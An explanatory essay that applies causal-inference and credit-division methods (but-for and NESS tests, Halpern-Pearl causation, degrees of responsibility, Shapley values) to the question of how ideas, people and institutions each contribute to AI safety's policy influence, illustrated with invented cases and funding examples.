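# Separating the contributions of ideas, people and institutions to AI safety's influence

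## Ideas, people and institutions: what is being separated, and why it is hard

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. People in the field do technical research on AI models and develop policy proposals for laws, standards and company rules. The field is small but has a reputation for being influential for its size. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2024 ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues on the "outsized policy sway" of a relatively small group.

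Ideas, people and institutions are the three channels through which AI safety work may change an outcome. When a government adopts something that AI safety researchers proposed, the proposal may have won on its merits, or somebody skilled may have been present when the decision was made. Or a well-funded organisation may have had the standing to get a hearing, and might have got one for almost any proposal it brought. Usually each explanation is partly true, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

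### The three channels

An idea is anything that another person can copy, such as a claim about what AI systems will do, a method for testing them, or a draft clause. A person contributes what they take with them when they leave an institution, namely their skill, judgement, contacts and the authority others grant them because of their record. An institution contributes what remains, such as money, a respected name, staff who stay on one subject for ten years, and regular access to officials. The formal powers of a post count as part of the institution's contribution because they pass to the next holder, while how a particular holder uses them counts as part of that person's.

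In a single policy memo, the text is an idea, knowing which aide to send it to is a personal contribution, and the letterhead is an institutional one. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, a practitioner's guide, argues that a think tank's influence often depends on its closeness to power and has little to do with the quality of its reports. That is one insider's opinion, but if it is right, much of the influence that seems to come from ideas actually comes from institutions' closeness to power.

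### What is removed, and what stays

In an invented case, a researcher at a think tank proposes that any company training a very large AI model must report its safety tests to a government office. She sends a memo to a former colleague who is now a legislative aide. The aide's boss trusts the think tank and approves the text, and the legislature passes it. A university group had posted nearly the same proposal six months earlier, but nobody in the legislature had read it.

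One way to judge whether an idea mattered is the but-for test, under which something counts as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Counterfactual impact is the size of the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause. Both require the analyst to describe a world that never existed, and there are several candidates for that world.

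| Removed | Left in place | What happens to the clause |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own proposal | The researcher, the think tank, the university paper | She looks for something to send, finds the university paper and sends that. The clause passes. |
| The proposal, from everybody | The researcher, the think tank | She sends a plan for voluntary audits. The law gets a different clause. |
| The researcher | The memo, on the think tank's website | The aide never opens it. No clause. |
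| The think tank | The researcher and her memo | The aide likes it and the boss strikes it out. No clause. |

The idea made no difference if "the idea" means this researcher thinking of it, but it was decisive if it means anyone thinking of it. The wording of the outcome matters just as much. If the outcome is "a clause on reporting safety tests", it would not have happened if nobody had thought of the proposal. If the outcome is "some clause about large AI models", it would still have happened, because the audit plan would have replaced the proposal.

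The top row also depends on letting the researcher react. If she did exactly what she did in the real world, minus the proposal, she would send nothing. People whose plans fall through do something else, so a fair estimate of counterfactual impact has to let her, the funders, rival think tanks and the aide change what they do.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) shows how such answers can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. In one example, a drug works only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when also taking the drug. Does the drug work for this patient? Here, the proposal corresponds to the drug and lobbying to the aspirin. Let P be 1 if the proposal exists anywhere and 0 otherwise, let L be 1 if somebody lobbies for it, and let C be 1 if the clause passes. The clause needs both a proposal and a lobbyist, so C = P × L. Nobody lobbies for a proposal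 that does not exist, so L = P.

- The total effect of the proposal is what happens to C when P goes from 0 to 1 and lobbying follows as it naturally would. C goes from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1.
- The natural direct effect holds lobbying at the level it would have had without the proposal, which is 0. C stays at 0, so the effect is 0.
- The controlled direct effect holds lobbying at a level the analyst picks. With L fixed at 1 the effect is 1, and with L fixed at 0 it is 0.

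So "the idea did nothing by itself" and "without the idea there would be no clause" are both correct descriptions of this case, but they are useful for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to write proposals, given how much lobbying proposals normally attract, needs the total effect, while someone who can also decide how much lobbying there will be needs the controlled effect.

In the invented case, the researcher, the think tank and the existence of the proposal each pass the but-for test for the reporting clause. In real cases, the outcome may be overdetermined, meaning that two causes are each enough to produce it, and then neither passes the test.

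### Why the channels arrive together

The table was easy to fill in because its facts were invented. Nobody can observe a real legislature both with and without a given memo. Medical researchers have the same problem with individual patients. As Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, each patient has one potential outcome for each treatment, but researchers can observe only the outcome of the treatment actually given. They compare groups instead, and the comparison fails when the groups differed to begin with. If a doctor gives one of two drugs mainly to the sicker patients, that drug will look worse than it is.

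This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and its effect is mistaken for the effect of the cause. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* distinguishes a confounder, which lies off the path from cause to effect, from a mediator, which lies on it. The distinction matters for separating the contributions of ideas and people. If the researcher lobbied because she had a good proposal, her lobbying is a mediator, part of how the idea worked, and an analyst who subtracts it as a rival explanation will understate the idea's contribution. If her old friendship with the aide led her to choose a proposal the aide already favoured, and also got it passed, the friendship is a confounder. An outside observer would see a memo followed by a law in both cases, which makes them hard to tell apart.

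The contributions of ideas, people and institutions are badly confounded in AI safety, partly because the field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 49 policy organisations with about 500 full-time staff between them, or roughly ten each. In an organisation that small, it is hard to separate the institution's influence from that of its best-known employees. On the technical side, *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces the field's research directions, finds recent activity concentrating around a handful of players, with the AI company Anthropic the most connected of them.

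Funding is even more concentrated. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of grant-makers, estimates that Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, out of about $550 million from all the funders it covers, with some double counting. Its forecasts for 2026 would bring Coefficient's share down from nearly three quarters to a little over half. A funder of that size can influence what organisations choose to do. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars advises donors and declares an interest in seeing more grant-makers, but grantees would recognise the pressure to anticipate a funder's views. If the funder's taste affects both which ideas people work on and which organisations grow, successful ideas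 and strong institutions will appear together whether or not one produced the other.

People also move between institutions. Jason Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses released government records to show that Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help develop AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's funding between 2019 and 2021, $97 million. Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

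It is very hard to say whether to credit those restrictions to the case for chip controls, to Buchanan's abilities or to CSET and its funder, because their influence reached the White House at the same time. The headline's word "shaped" is stronger than the records support. According to the article itself, ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views, and donors often support people who already agree with them. The link may therefore be confounded, since a shared prior conviction could account for both the grant and the policy. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff."

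Matheny then went to run RAND, a much larger research organisation, where the same pattern appeared. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in a single year for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute, which places AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND, and Matheny sat on Horizon's board. The letter is partisan and its central charge is censorship, and overlapping boards do not show who persuaded whom. Still, these ties would make a simple comparison of RAND's influence with Open Philanthropy's close to meaningless.

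Political scientists know this problem from the study of revolutions and coups. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, criticises the habit of "loading up" explanations with causes that were all present whenever the outcome occurred. One study of Latin American governments listed five conditions for the success of a certain kind of regime. The regime took hold where all five were broadly favourable and did not where they were unfavourable, so the cases could not show whether all five conditions mattered or only one. In Fearon's view, an analyst can separate such causes only by finding new cases in which one is present without the others, or by arguing, with evidence, about what would have happened had one of them been missing.

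A change of government can partly separate ideas from the people who promoted them. The Trump administration replaced Biden's officials in 2025 and opposed their approach to AI. In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* reported that the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had criticised. This is some evidence that the ideas could influence policy without the officials who first promoted them. It is weaker evidence that they could do so without any people or institutions promoting them, because the think tanks, funders and companies around those officials were still in Washington, and AI systems had become far more capable, which might push any government towards similar policies.

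### Cause, credit and the next grant

People who ask about influence tend to confuse what caused an outcome, how to share the credit for it, and what to fund next. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) uses a lawsuit to separate questions about cause from questions about decisions. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Each had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused hers. In the two test cases, the court held that the plaintiffs could not establish the second claim.

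A woman deciding whether to take a drug needs forecasts of her risk of diabetes with and without it, and good data can supply both. If she has already taken the drug and developed diabetes, the question is whether the drug caused it. Dawid and Musio argue that answering this requires counterfactuals and involves some arbitrariness, which further information can reduce but in general cannot eliminate. Whether a particular memo produced a particular law is the same kind of question. A funder choosing between two think tanks, like the woman deciding whether to take the drug, needs forecasts, and can sometimes decide well without settling who was responsible for the last law.

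The funder has problems too. Just as patients who want a treatment may differ in health from those who do not, organisations that win grants may already have been better connected, in which case comparing them with organisations that went without would overstate the grants' effect. A real past success may also be impossible to repeat, as when the aide in the invented case changes jobs and the researcher loses their best contact. The value of a grant depends, too, on whether someone else would have paid. Lewars thinks that for many grantees nobody could replace the main funder. That would make each of its grants matter more to the recipient, but it would not show whether the recipient's ideas are good.

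Dividing credit is a further problem, because it requires a rule as well as facts. Tort law separates the two steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several people's acts were each necessary for a harm, each person is commonly liable for all of it. Where courts do divide liability, they weigh degrees of fault as well as the strength of each causal connection. Two people could agree on every fact about the researcher, the aide and the think tank and still divide the credit differently if one rewards originality and the other rewards effort.

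### Attention, text and behaviour

Claims of influence also refer to different levels of effect. The lowest is attention, such as headlines, meetings, or a politician who now worries about AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* divides policymakers at this level into those who know that serious people are concerned, those who are convinced themselves, those who actively push for safety, and those who push even when doing so harms their own interests. The next level is adopted text, such as a clause in a law or a line in a company's safety policy. The highest is a change in what developers do or in the risk that their systems pose.

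Success at one level is poor evidence of success at the next. An open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development won wide coverage, but Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, judged that it did nothing to slow the technology. Similarly, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that most basic safety practices have been known from the start, but that companies under competitive pressure do not adopt them without enforcement.

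Risk is the level that people in the field care about most, and the hardest to measure. The same essay reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's tentative estimate that the chance of an AI takeover would fall from about 45% with roughly today's effort to about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. Neither number can be checked against a record. An estimate of how far one memo lowered the risk would have to rest on figures like these, and would also carry the uncertainty about who caused what.

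Adopted text is easier to study because it has a date, exact words and often earlier drafts. Compute thresholds are especially easy to trace because a specific number can be followed through memos, drafts and testimony. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to a model or its developer. The best-known American threshold, in a 2023 executive order, was 10^26 operations. A threshold can become law and still have no effect if no company trains a model that large, or if those that do were already running the tests.

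## Why the three contributions need not add up to the whole

In the invented case, all three channels pass the but-for test, so converting those results into percentages would credit each channel with 100% of the reporting clause, or 300% in total. The arithmetic is correct, but how much the clause depended on a channel is different from what share of the clause was due to it, and the degrees of dependence need not add up to any particular total.

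### Three ways for causes to combine

The table shows how one outcome, a clause in a law, depends on three possible causes: an idea, a person and an institution. Each cause is either present (1) or absent (0). In structure A, the clause passes only if all three are present. In structure B, any one of them is enough. In structure C, the clause passes only if the idea is present along with the person or the institution. The last three columns show whether the clause passes under each structure.

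| Idea | Person | Institution | A: all three needed | B: any one enough | C: idea plus either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The invented case has structure A. Structure B can fit a loosely stated outcome, such as "some reporting duty for large AI models", though it sounds odd because an idea cannot lobby for itself. Officials might have copied a published proposal without prompting, a trusted adviser might have devised a similar duty without reading the proposal, and a standards agency might have issued one as routine business. Structure C fits a proposal with two capable advocates, such as a former aide with friends in the legislature and a think tank whose letters policymakers read.

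To apply the but-for test, start from the top row, where everything is present, and switch off one channel at a time.

- In A the clause fails every time, so each channel gets 100%, a total of 300%.
- In B the clause survives every time, so each channel gets 0%, although without all three there would be no clause.
- In C the clause fails only without the idea. The idea gets 100%, and the person and the institution get 0%.

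Structure C may be the most misleading, because its contributions happen to add up to 100%, which makes them look like a proper division. A funder could conclude that people and institutions were irrelevant, when the clause would have failed if both had been missing.

The 300% total in structure A is not a contradiction, because removing any one of the three channels eliminates the same clause. But if a different funder had paid for each channel, all three could truthfully report that the clause would not exist without their grant, and a reader who added up their reports would count one clause three times.

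Zeros like those in structure B also appear in engineering. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures how far each moving agent limits what the others can do. When two agents accelerate towards a stationary third agent between them, each scores 0 for restricting it, though together they leave it no feasible move. The paper recommends measures of group responsibility for such cases.

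Crediting contributors with whatever they added on arrival fails as well. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, imagine a farmer and her wife shifting a lump of hardened magma that is too heavy for one person. The first to take hold achieves nothing and the second achieves everything, though both were necessary. A farmer who judged by the first worker's result would never hire a second. Similarly, a funder who paid for proposals, saw no laws and gave up before paying anyone to promote them would have learned nothing about what the pair could do. (The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over the possible orders of arrival.)

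### Preemption and timing

A truth table records which combinations produce the clause, but not how or when. Suppose a think tank and a university group each write a memo good enough to persuade the legislative aide on its own. If she reads both on the same morning, the clause is symmetrically overdetermined. If she reads the think tank's memo on Monday and drafts the clause before the university's memo arrives on Thursday, the case is one of preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes preemption as a pattern in which two routes could each have been sufficient, but something prevents one of them from operating.

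Both versions have the same truth table, a two-cause form of structure B, and neither memo passes the but-for test for whether the clause exists. Most people would still say that Monday's memo produced the clause and Thursday's did not. In the standard example, which *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses throughout, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first.

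Without Monday's memo, the clause would have come three days later, but removing just one of the two simultaneous memos would not have changed the date. So if the outcome is "the aide had drafted the clause by Tuesday", the think tank's memo passes the but-for test in the preemption case, and neither memo passes it in the simultaneous case.

The backup may never have started, which can make it harder to detect. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) discusses a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot only if the trainee loses their nerve. The trainee shoots, so the supervisor does nothing. Philosophers call this early preemption, and they call the case of Suzy and Billy, where the backup is already under way, late preemption. A university memo that arrived too late is still in the files with a date on it, but a university group that turned to something else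 after hearing that the think tank was handling the matter may have left no record. An analyst would then find no backup and overestimate the think tank's counterfactual impact.

### Repairs from philosophy and law

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. In structure C, the idea and the person together are sufficient for the clause but not necessary, because the idea and the institution would also be sufficient. The person is a necessary part of the first pair but is not sufficient alone. The person therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the institution, which corrects the two zeros. Taken literally, the definition excludes structure B, where each channel is sufficient alone, but Mackie had a looser version for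 such cases.

The philosopher David Lewis objected to all such accounts, which define causes by what regularly suffices for what. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) explains that he thought they went wrong on effects, by-products and preempted causes. For example, a press release could accompany every new clause without helping to cause it.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test in response to the flaws of the but-for test. Under his NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, all of which actually occurred. In structure B, the idea alone is such a set, because it is sufficient by itself and removing it leaves nothing. All three channels therefore count as causes in all three structures. This corrects the zeros that the but-for test produces, but because every channel gets the same result, a funder cannot use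 the test to identify which contribution was unnecessary for the law.

The NESS test is most disputed in cases of preemption. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) takes an example from Wright in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's poisoning a cause. Wright answered that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replied that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death either way, and that the test doesn't define "sufficient".

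Beckers writes the causal laws as equations and follows each chain of causes step by step. He also requires that a cause make a difference to how the outcome came about. If the think tank had stayed silent, its silence would have brought in the university group, and the clause would still have passed, but by a different route. That difference is enough for the think tank's memo to count as a cause.

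Writing down equations first is also the basis of the account developed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the most influential account of actual causation. Actual causation holds between particular events, such as this memo and this law, as opposed to memos and laws in general. In Halpern's 2015 version, a factor caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

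1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. With some set of other variables held at the values they actually had (the set may be empty), changing the factor would have removed the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the factor meets the first two conditions.

For the two memos, the analyst adds a variable for whether the aide acted on the university's memo, which she did not. If the analyst holds that fixed and removes the think tank's memo, there is no clause, so the think tank's memo was a cause. The same test does not make the university's memo a cause, because the aide had already acted on the other one. In structure B, all the other channels were actually present, so the clause remains if any of them is held fixed. It disappears only when all three are removed, so the three together form one cause and each is only part of it. Earlier versions of the definition let the analyst treat the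 other channels as absent, which makes each channel a cause in its own right. Halpern sees arguments for both treatments.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the causal model. Halpern (2014) discusses two polluters, one discharging 15 units of effluent and the other 13, where 14 units are enough to cause injury. Under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition, the smaller polluter was not a cause if the larger one could only have discharged 15 units or none, but it was a cause if the larger one could have discharged 4. Likewise, whether a minor funder helped to cause a law could depend on whether the major funder might have given less. Halpern regards this as a virtue because it shifts the argument to which model fits the world.

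Credit for prevention is harder to assign, and much safety work aims at prevention. In an example from Halpern (2015), a bodyguard puts an antidote in the intended victim's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never poisoned it. The antidote caused the victim's survival under the earlier definitions of causation, but under the 2015 definition it is only part of a cause, along with the assassin's restraint. A think tank that prepares a rebuttal to an amendment nobody proposes is in the bodyguard's position. In a variant of the example, the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there. The antidote is then a cause of survival under all three definitions, unless the analyst adds assumptions about what behaviour is normal.

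There is still no agreed definition of causation. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. Beckers (2026) examines seven definitions, supposedly of three competing types, that Andreas and Günther published over a series of papers. Beckers proves that the latest is equivalent to an earlier one and can be rewritten as the type it was meant to replace. Some philosophers now argue for using several definitions side by side.

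### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions determine only whether a factor was a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* also gives each factor a degree of responsibility. This is 0 if the factor was not a cause and 1/(k + 1) if it was, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. The measure builds on the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition, so the analyst may switch other factors off.

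In structure B, the clause depends on the idea only once the person and the institution are both gone, so k is 2 and the idea's score is 1/3. In structure C, the person becomes critical once the institution is gone, so the person's score is 1/2.

| Structure and channel | But-for test | NESS test | 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: idea, person, institution | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 each |
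| B: idea, person, institution | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/3 each |
| C: idea | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 |
| C: person, institution | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 each |

The scores remove the misleading zeros and still distinguish a contribution that was essential to the law from one that had substitutes. But they are not shares, because they need not add up to 1. They total 3 in A and 2 in C, and the total of 1 in B is a coincidence. For example, when a candidate wins 11–0, each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others must switch before one vote matters, so the eleven scores add up to 11/6.

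An analyst who does not know which structure applies can average the scores across structures. Chockler and Halpern call this expected degree of responsibility the degree of blame, and usually base it on what a person believed before acting. If A, B and C are equally likely, the idea's expected score is (1 + 1/3 + 1)/3, or about 0.78, and the person's is (1 + 1/3 + 1/2)/3, or about 0.61. The two scores differ only because of structure C, so evidence about whether the person had a substitute would be more useful than a more precise calculation.

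Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their "degree of responsibility". The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1, though the second could fairly say that others were involved. The score is also awkward in cases of preemption. Suzy's score is 1 if the analyst may imagine Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if his perfect aim makes that too far-fetched. Tort liability need not follow these fractions. If both rocks hit at once and break a $100 bottle, each thrower scores 1/2, but under joint and several liability the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

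The measure also ignores how many ways a factor could have produced the outcome. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies the same kind of score for database queries, argues that a factor belonging to more of the minimal sufficient sets should score higher, other things being equal. Suppose a think tank could have got either of two proposals adopted, and a lone adviser could have got only a third one adopted. Both score 1/2, because each becomes critical once the other is removed. Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition". He cites experiments suggesting that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the measure, and later ones suggesting that people also consider how many ways a factor could have produced the outcome.

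### Why "what share?" may have no answer

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic argument against dividing up interacting causes. He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution fairly. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd. Causes make separate, measurable contributions only when they work independently. In structure A, no part of the clause comes from the idea, the person or the institution alone, so there are no separate contributions to compare.

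Researchers often respond by changing the question. They collect many cases and use analysis of variance to ask how much of the variation in results goes with variation in each cause. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, but the difficulty is easy to show with laws. Suppose a clause passes only when a campaign has both a good proposal and a skilled advocate. Of 100 campaigns, 90 have a good proposal and 10 have a skilled advocate, with no connection between the two. Nine campaigns have both, and those nine succeed. With p = 0.9 for proposals and q = 0.1 for advocates, the variance divides as follows:

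- Advocates account for p²q(1 − q) = 0.0729, or 89% of the total.
- Proposals account for q²p(1 − p) = 0.0009, or 1%.
- The interaction accounts for p(1 − p)q(1 − q) = 0.0081, or 10%.

If the numbers are reversed, so that 10 campaigns have a good proposal and 90 have a skilled advocate, proposals account for 89% of the variance and advocates for 1%, although laws pass under the same rule. The percentages reflect which ingredient was scarce. If every campaign had a good proposal, proposals would account for none of the variance, even though no law could pass without one. Removing that source of variation would also raise the total variance from 0.0819 to 0.09. Lewontin shows that the same thing can happen with genes and environments.

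It is still useful to know what is scarce. In the first set of campaigns, supplying a missing advocate raises the chance of success by 90 percentage points on average, while supplying a missing proposal raises it by 10. That difference could decide what the next grant funds, but it does not mean that advocates deserve 89% of the credit for the nine laws already passed. Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of analysis of variance and proposes a different measure of causal strength. However, causal strength does not determine shares of credit, because all three channels in structure A can be as strong as possible at once.

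### How much later, or how much weaker?

Even when we can't say what share of an outcome each contribution produced, we can sometimes say how a contribution changed the outcome's timing or strength, because that requires comparing two versions of the outcome rather than dividing one into parts. For example, the reporting clause might have structure B, passing as long as any channel remains, while its date and penalties vary.

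| Removed | Month in which the clause passes | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | $10 million |
| The researcher | 16 | $10 million |
| The think tank | 12 | $2 million |
| The proposal, from everybody | 22 | $1 million |
| All three | Never | None |

Each channel still gets zero credit for whether the clause passes. But the researcher brought it forward by six months, the think tank brought it forward by two months and added $8 million to the maximum fine, and the proposal brought it forward by a year and added $9 million. These differences need not add up to the whole either. The time differences total 20 months, but without any of the three channels the clause would never pass.

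Halpern's 2015 framework can represent both kinds of question. An analyst can replace "the bottle shatters" with a series of variables, one for each moment, that record whether the bottle has shattered by then. In another of his examples, lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start a forest fire, so each is only part of a cause of it. If the model also includes how intense the fire was, or which mechanism started it, each becomes a cause on its own.

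The description of the outcome can also be too detailed. If it includes the minute of the vote and the placing of every comma, an aide's late train counts as a cause of the law. The sensible level of detail depends on what the clause is for. A six-month delay matters if a company uses that time to train a model the clause would have covered. A delay of three days usually does not matter, unless it makes the bill miss the end of the session and wait another year.

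To estimate the delay, an analyst has to work out when the backup would have succeeded. A dated rival draft helps, as does evidence that someone else reached the same proposal independently. The estimate is weakest in cases of early preemption, where the backup group stopped before writing anything.

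## Dividing credit with the Shapley value

Three funders reporting the same law need shares of credit that add up to the whole, or the law will be counted three times. Knowing that the researcher brought the clause forward by six months does not give them those shares. The usual method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. It gives each contributor the average value they add across all the orders in which contributors could join.

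### The formula and the six orders

Shapley's setting is a cooperative game with n players. A function v gives the value v(S) that each group of players S, called a coalition, could produce by itself, and the empty coalition produces nothing. Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, give the share of player i as:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

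The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is what i adds by joining S.

Shapley proved that only this rule has four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what everybody produces together.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
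- Symmetry: two players who add the same to every coalition get the same share.
- Linearity: credit for two outcomes together is the sum of the credit for each. An analyst can divide the credit for a law clause by clause and add up the results.

None of these refers to effort, cost or originality. If two channels add the same amounts, they get the same credit, even if one involved ten years of work on the clause and the other an afternoon.

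Suppose the reporting clause is worth 100. In structure A, it requires the idea, the person and the institution. In structure B, any one of them is enough. In structure C, it requires the idea and at least one of the other two. The three can be added in six orders, and in each order one addition raises the value from 0 to 100.

| Order of arrival | A: who adds the 100 | B: who adds the 100 | C: who adds the 100 |
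|---|---|---|---|
| Idea, person, institution | Institution | Idea | Person |
| Idea, institution, person | Person | Idea | Institution |
| Person, idea, institution | Institution | Person | Idea |
| Person, institution, idea | Idea | Person | Idea |
| Institution, idea, person | Person | Institution | Idea |
| Institution, person, idea | Idea | Institution | Idea |
| **Average: idea / person / institution** | **33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3** | **33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3** | **66.7 / 16.7 / 16.7** |

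In structure A, the last channel to arrive gets all the credit, and in B the first does. Each channel arrives last in two of the six possible orders and first in two, so both structures give each channel a third. In C, the idea adds the 100 unless it arrives first. Game theorists call structure C the glove game, in which one player has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and only a pair can be sold.

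The shares now total 100 in every structure, and the person and the institution in C no longer get zero.

### What the shares leave out

Closing the think tank would have prevented the clause in A but made no difference in B, yet its Shapley value is 33.3 in both. A funder therefore cannot tell from the Shapley value alone whether a channel was replaceable. The but-for results and the degree of responsibility (1 in A, 1/3 in B) distinguish the two structures, but neither divides the credit into shares.

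An interaction index recovers the difference while staying within Shapley's framework. For two players i and j, the analyst starts with some coalition S of the others and calculates:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is what the two add jointly minus what each would add separately. With three players there are only two cases to average, one with the third player absent and one with the third player present. (With more players, the average uses weights like those in the Shapley formula.)

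In structure A, the idea and the person add nothing without the institution, jointly or separately, so the result is 0. With the institution, they add 100 jointly and nothing separately, so the result is 100, and the average is +50. In structure B, without the institution, they add 100 jointly and 100 each separately, so the result is 100 − 200 = −100. With the institution, they add nothing, so the result is 0, and the average is −50.

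| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and person | +50 | −50 | +50 |
| Idea and institution | +50 | −50 | +50 |
| Person and institution | +50 | −50 | −50 |

A positive number means the two channels need each other, and a negative number means they can substitute for each other. In C, the idea needs an advocate, and the two advocates are substitutes.

Harsanyi dividends make it easier to see why the shares are the same in A and B. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek, 2022) uses them for a related problem in statistics. A coalition's dividend is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In A the only dividend is 100, for the full trio. In B each single channel has a dividend of 100, each pair −100 and the trio +100. The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the coalition's members, so in B the idea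 gets 100 on its own, loses 50 in each of its two pairs and gets 33.3 from the trio. The total is 33.3, as in A, so averaging has removed the information about substitutes.

### Ideas cannot arrive alone

The formula assumes that every coalition could have acted by itself. The researcher and the think tank can each lobby without the other, but an idea cannot act without someone to promote it. It is unclear whether v(idea) is zero or undefined.

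The choice of v(idea) changes the shares in structure B. If officials would have copied the published proposal without prompting, v(idea) is 100 and the idea's share is 33.3. In that case the officials are the idea's carriers, and the analyst has left them out of the game. If the analyst enters 0 instead, the idea becomes a null player, because the person and the institution can each produce the clause without it. The idea's share falls to 0, and the person and the institution get 50 each.

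Game theorists have methods for games in which some coalitions cannot form. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) excludes those coalitions and, if the remaining ones meet a technical condition, derives a solution that matches the Shapley value whenever every coalition is possible. Earlier, the mathematicians Faigle and Kern devised games with precedence constraints, in which some players can join only after others. The analyst discards the joining orders that break a constraint and averages over the rest.

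The table applies this averaging to two possible constraints. Shares are in the order idea / person / institution.

| Constraint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 66.7 / 16.7 / 16.7 |
| The idea cannot come first | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| The person must come before the idea | 66.7 / 0 / 33.3 | 0 / 66.7 / 33.3 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

Faigle and Kern's framework strictly covers only the last row, because the analyst must name the particular player who has to come first. Stern and Tettenhorst's method allows the looser condition that either the person or the institution must come first. In the glove game, it also gives all the credit to the player who cannot go first.

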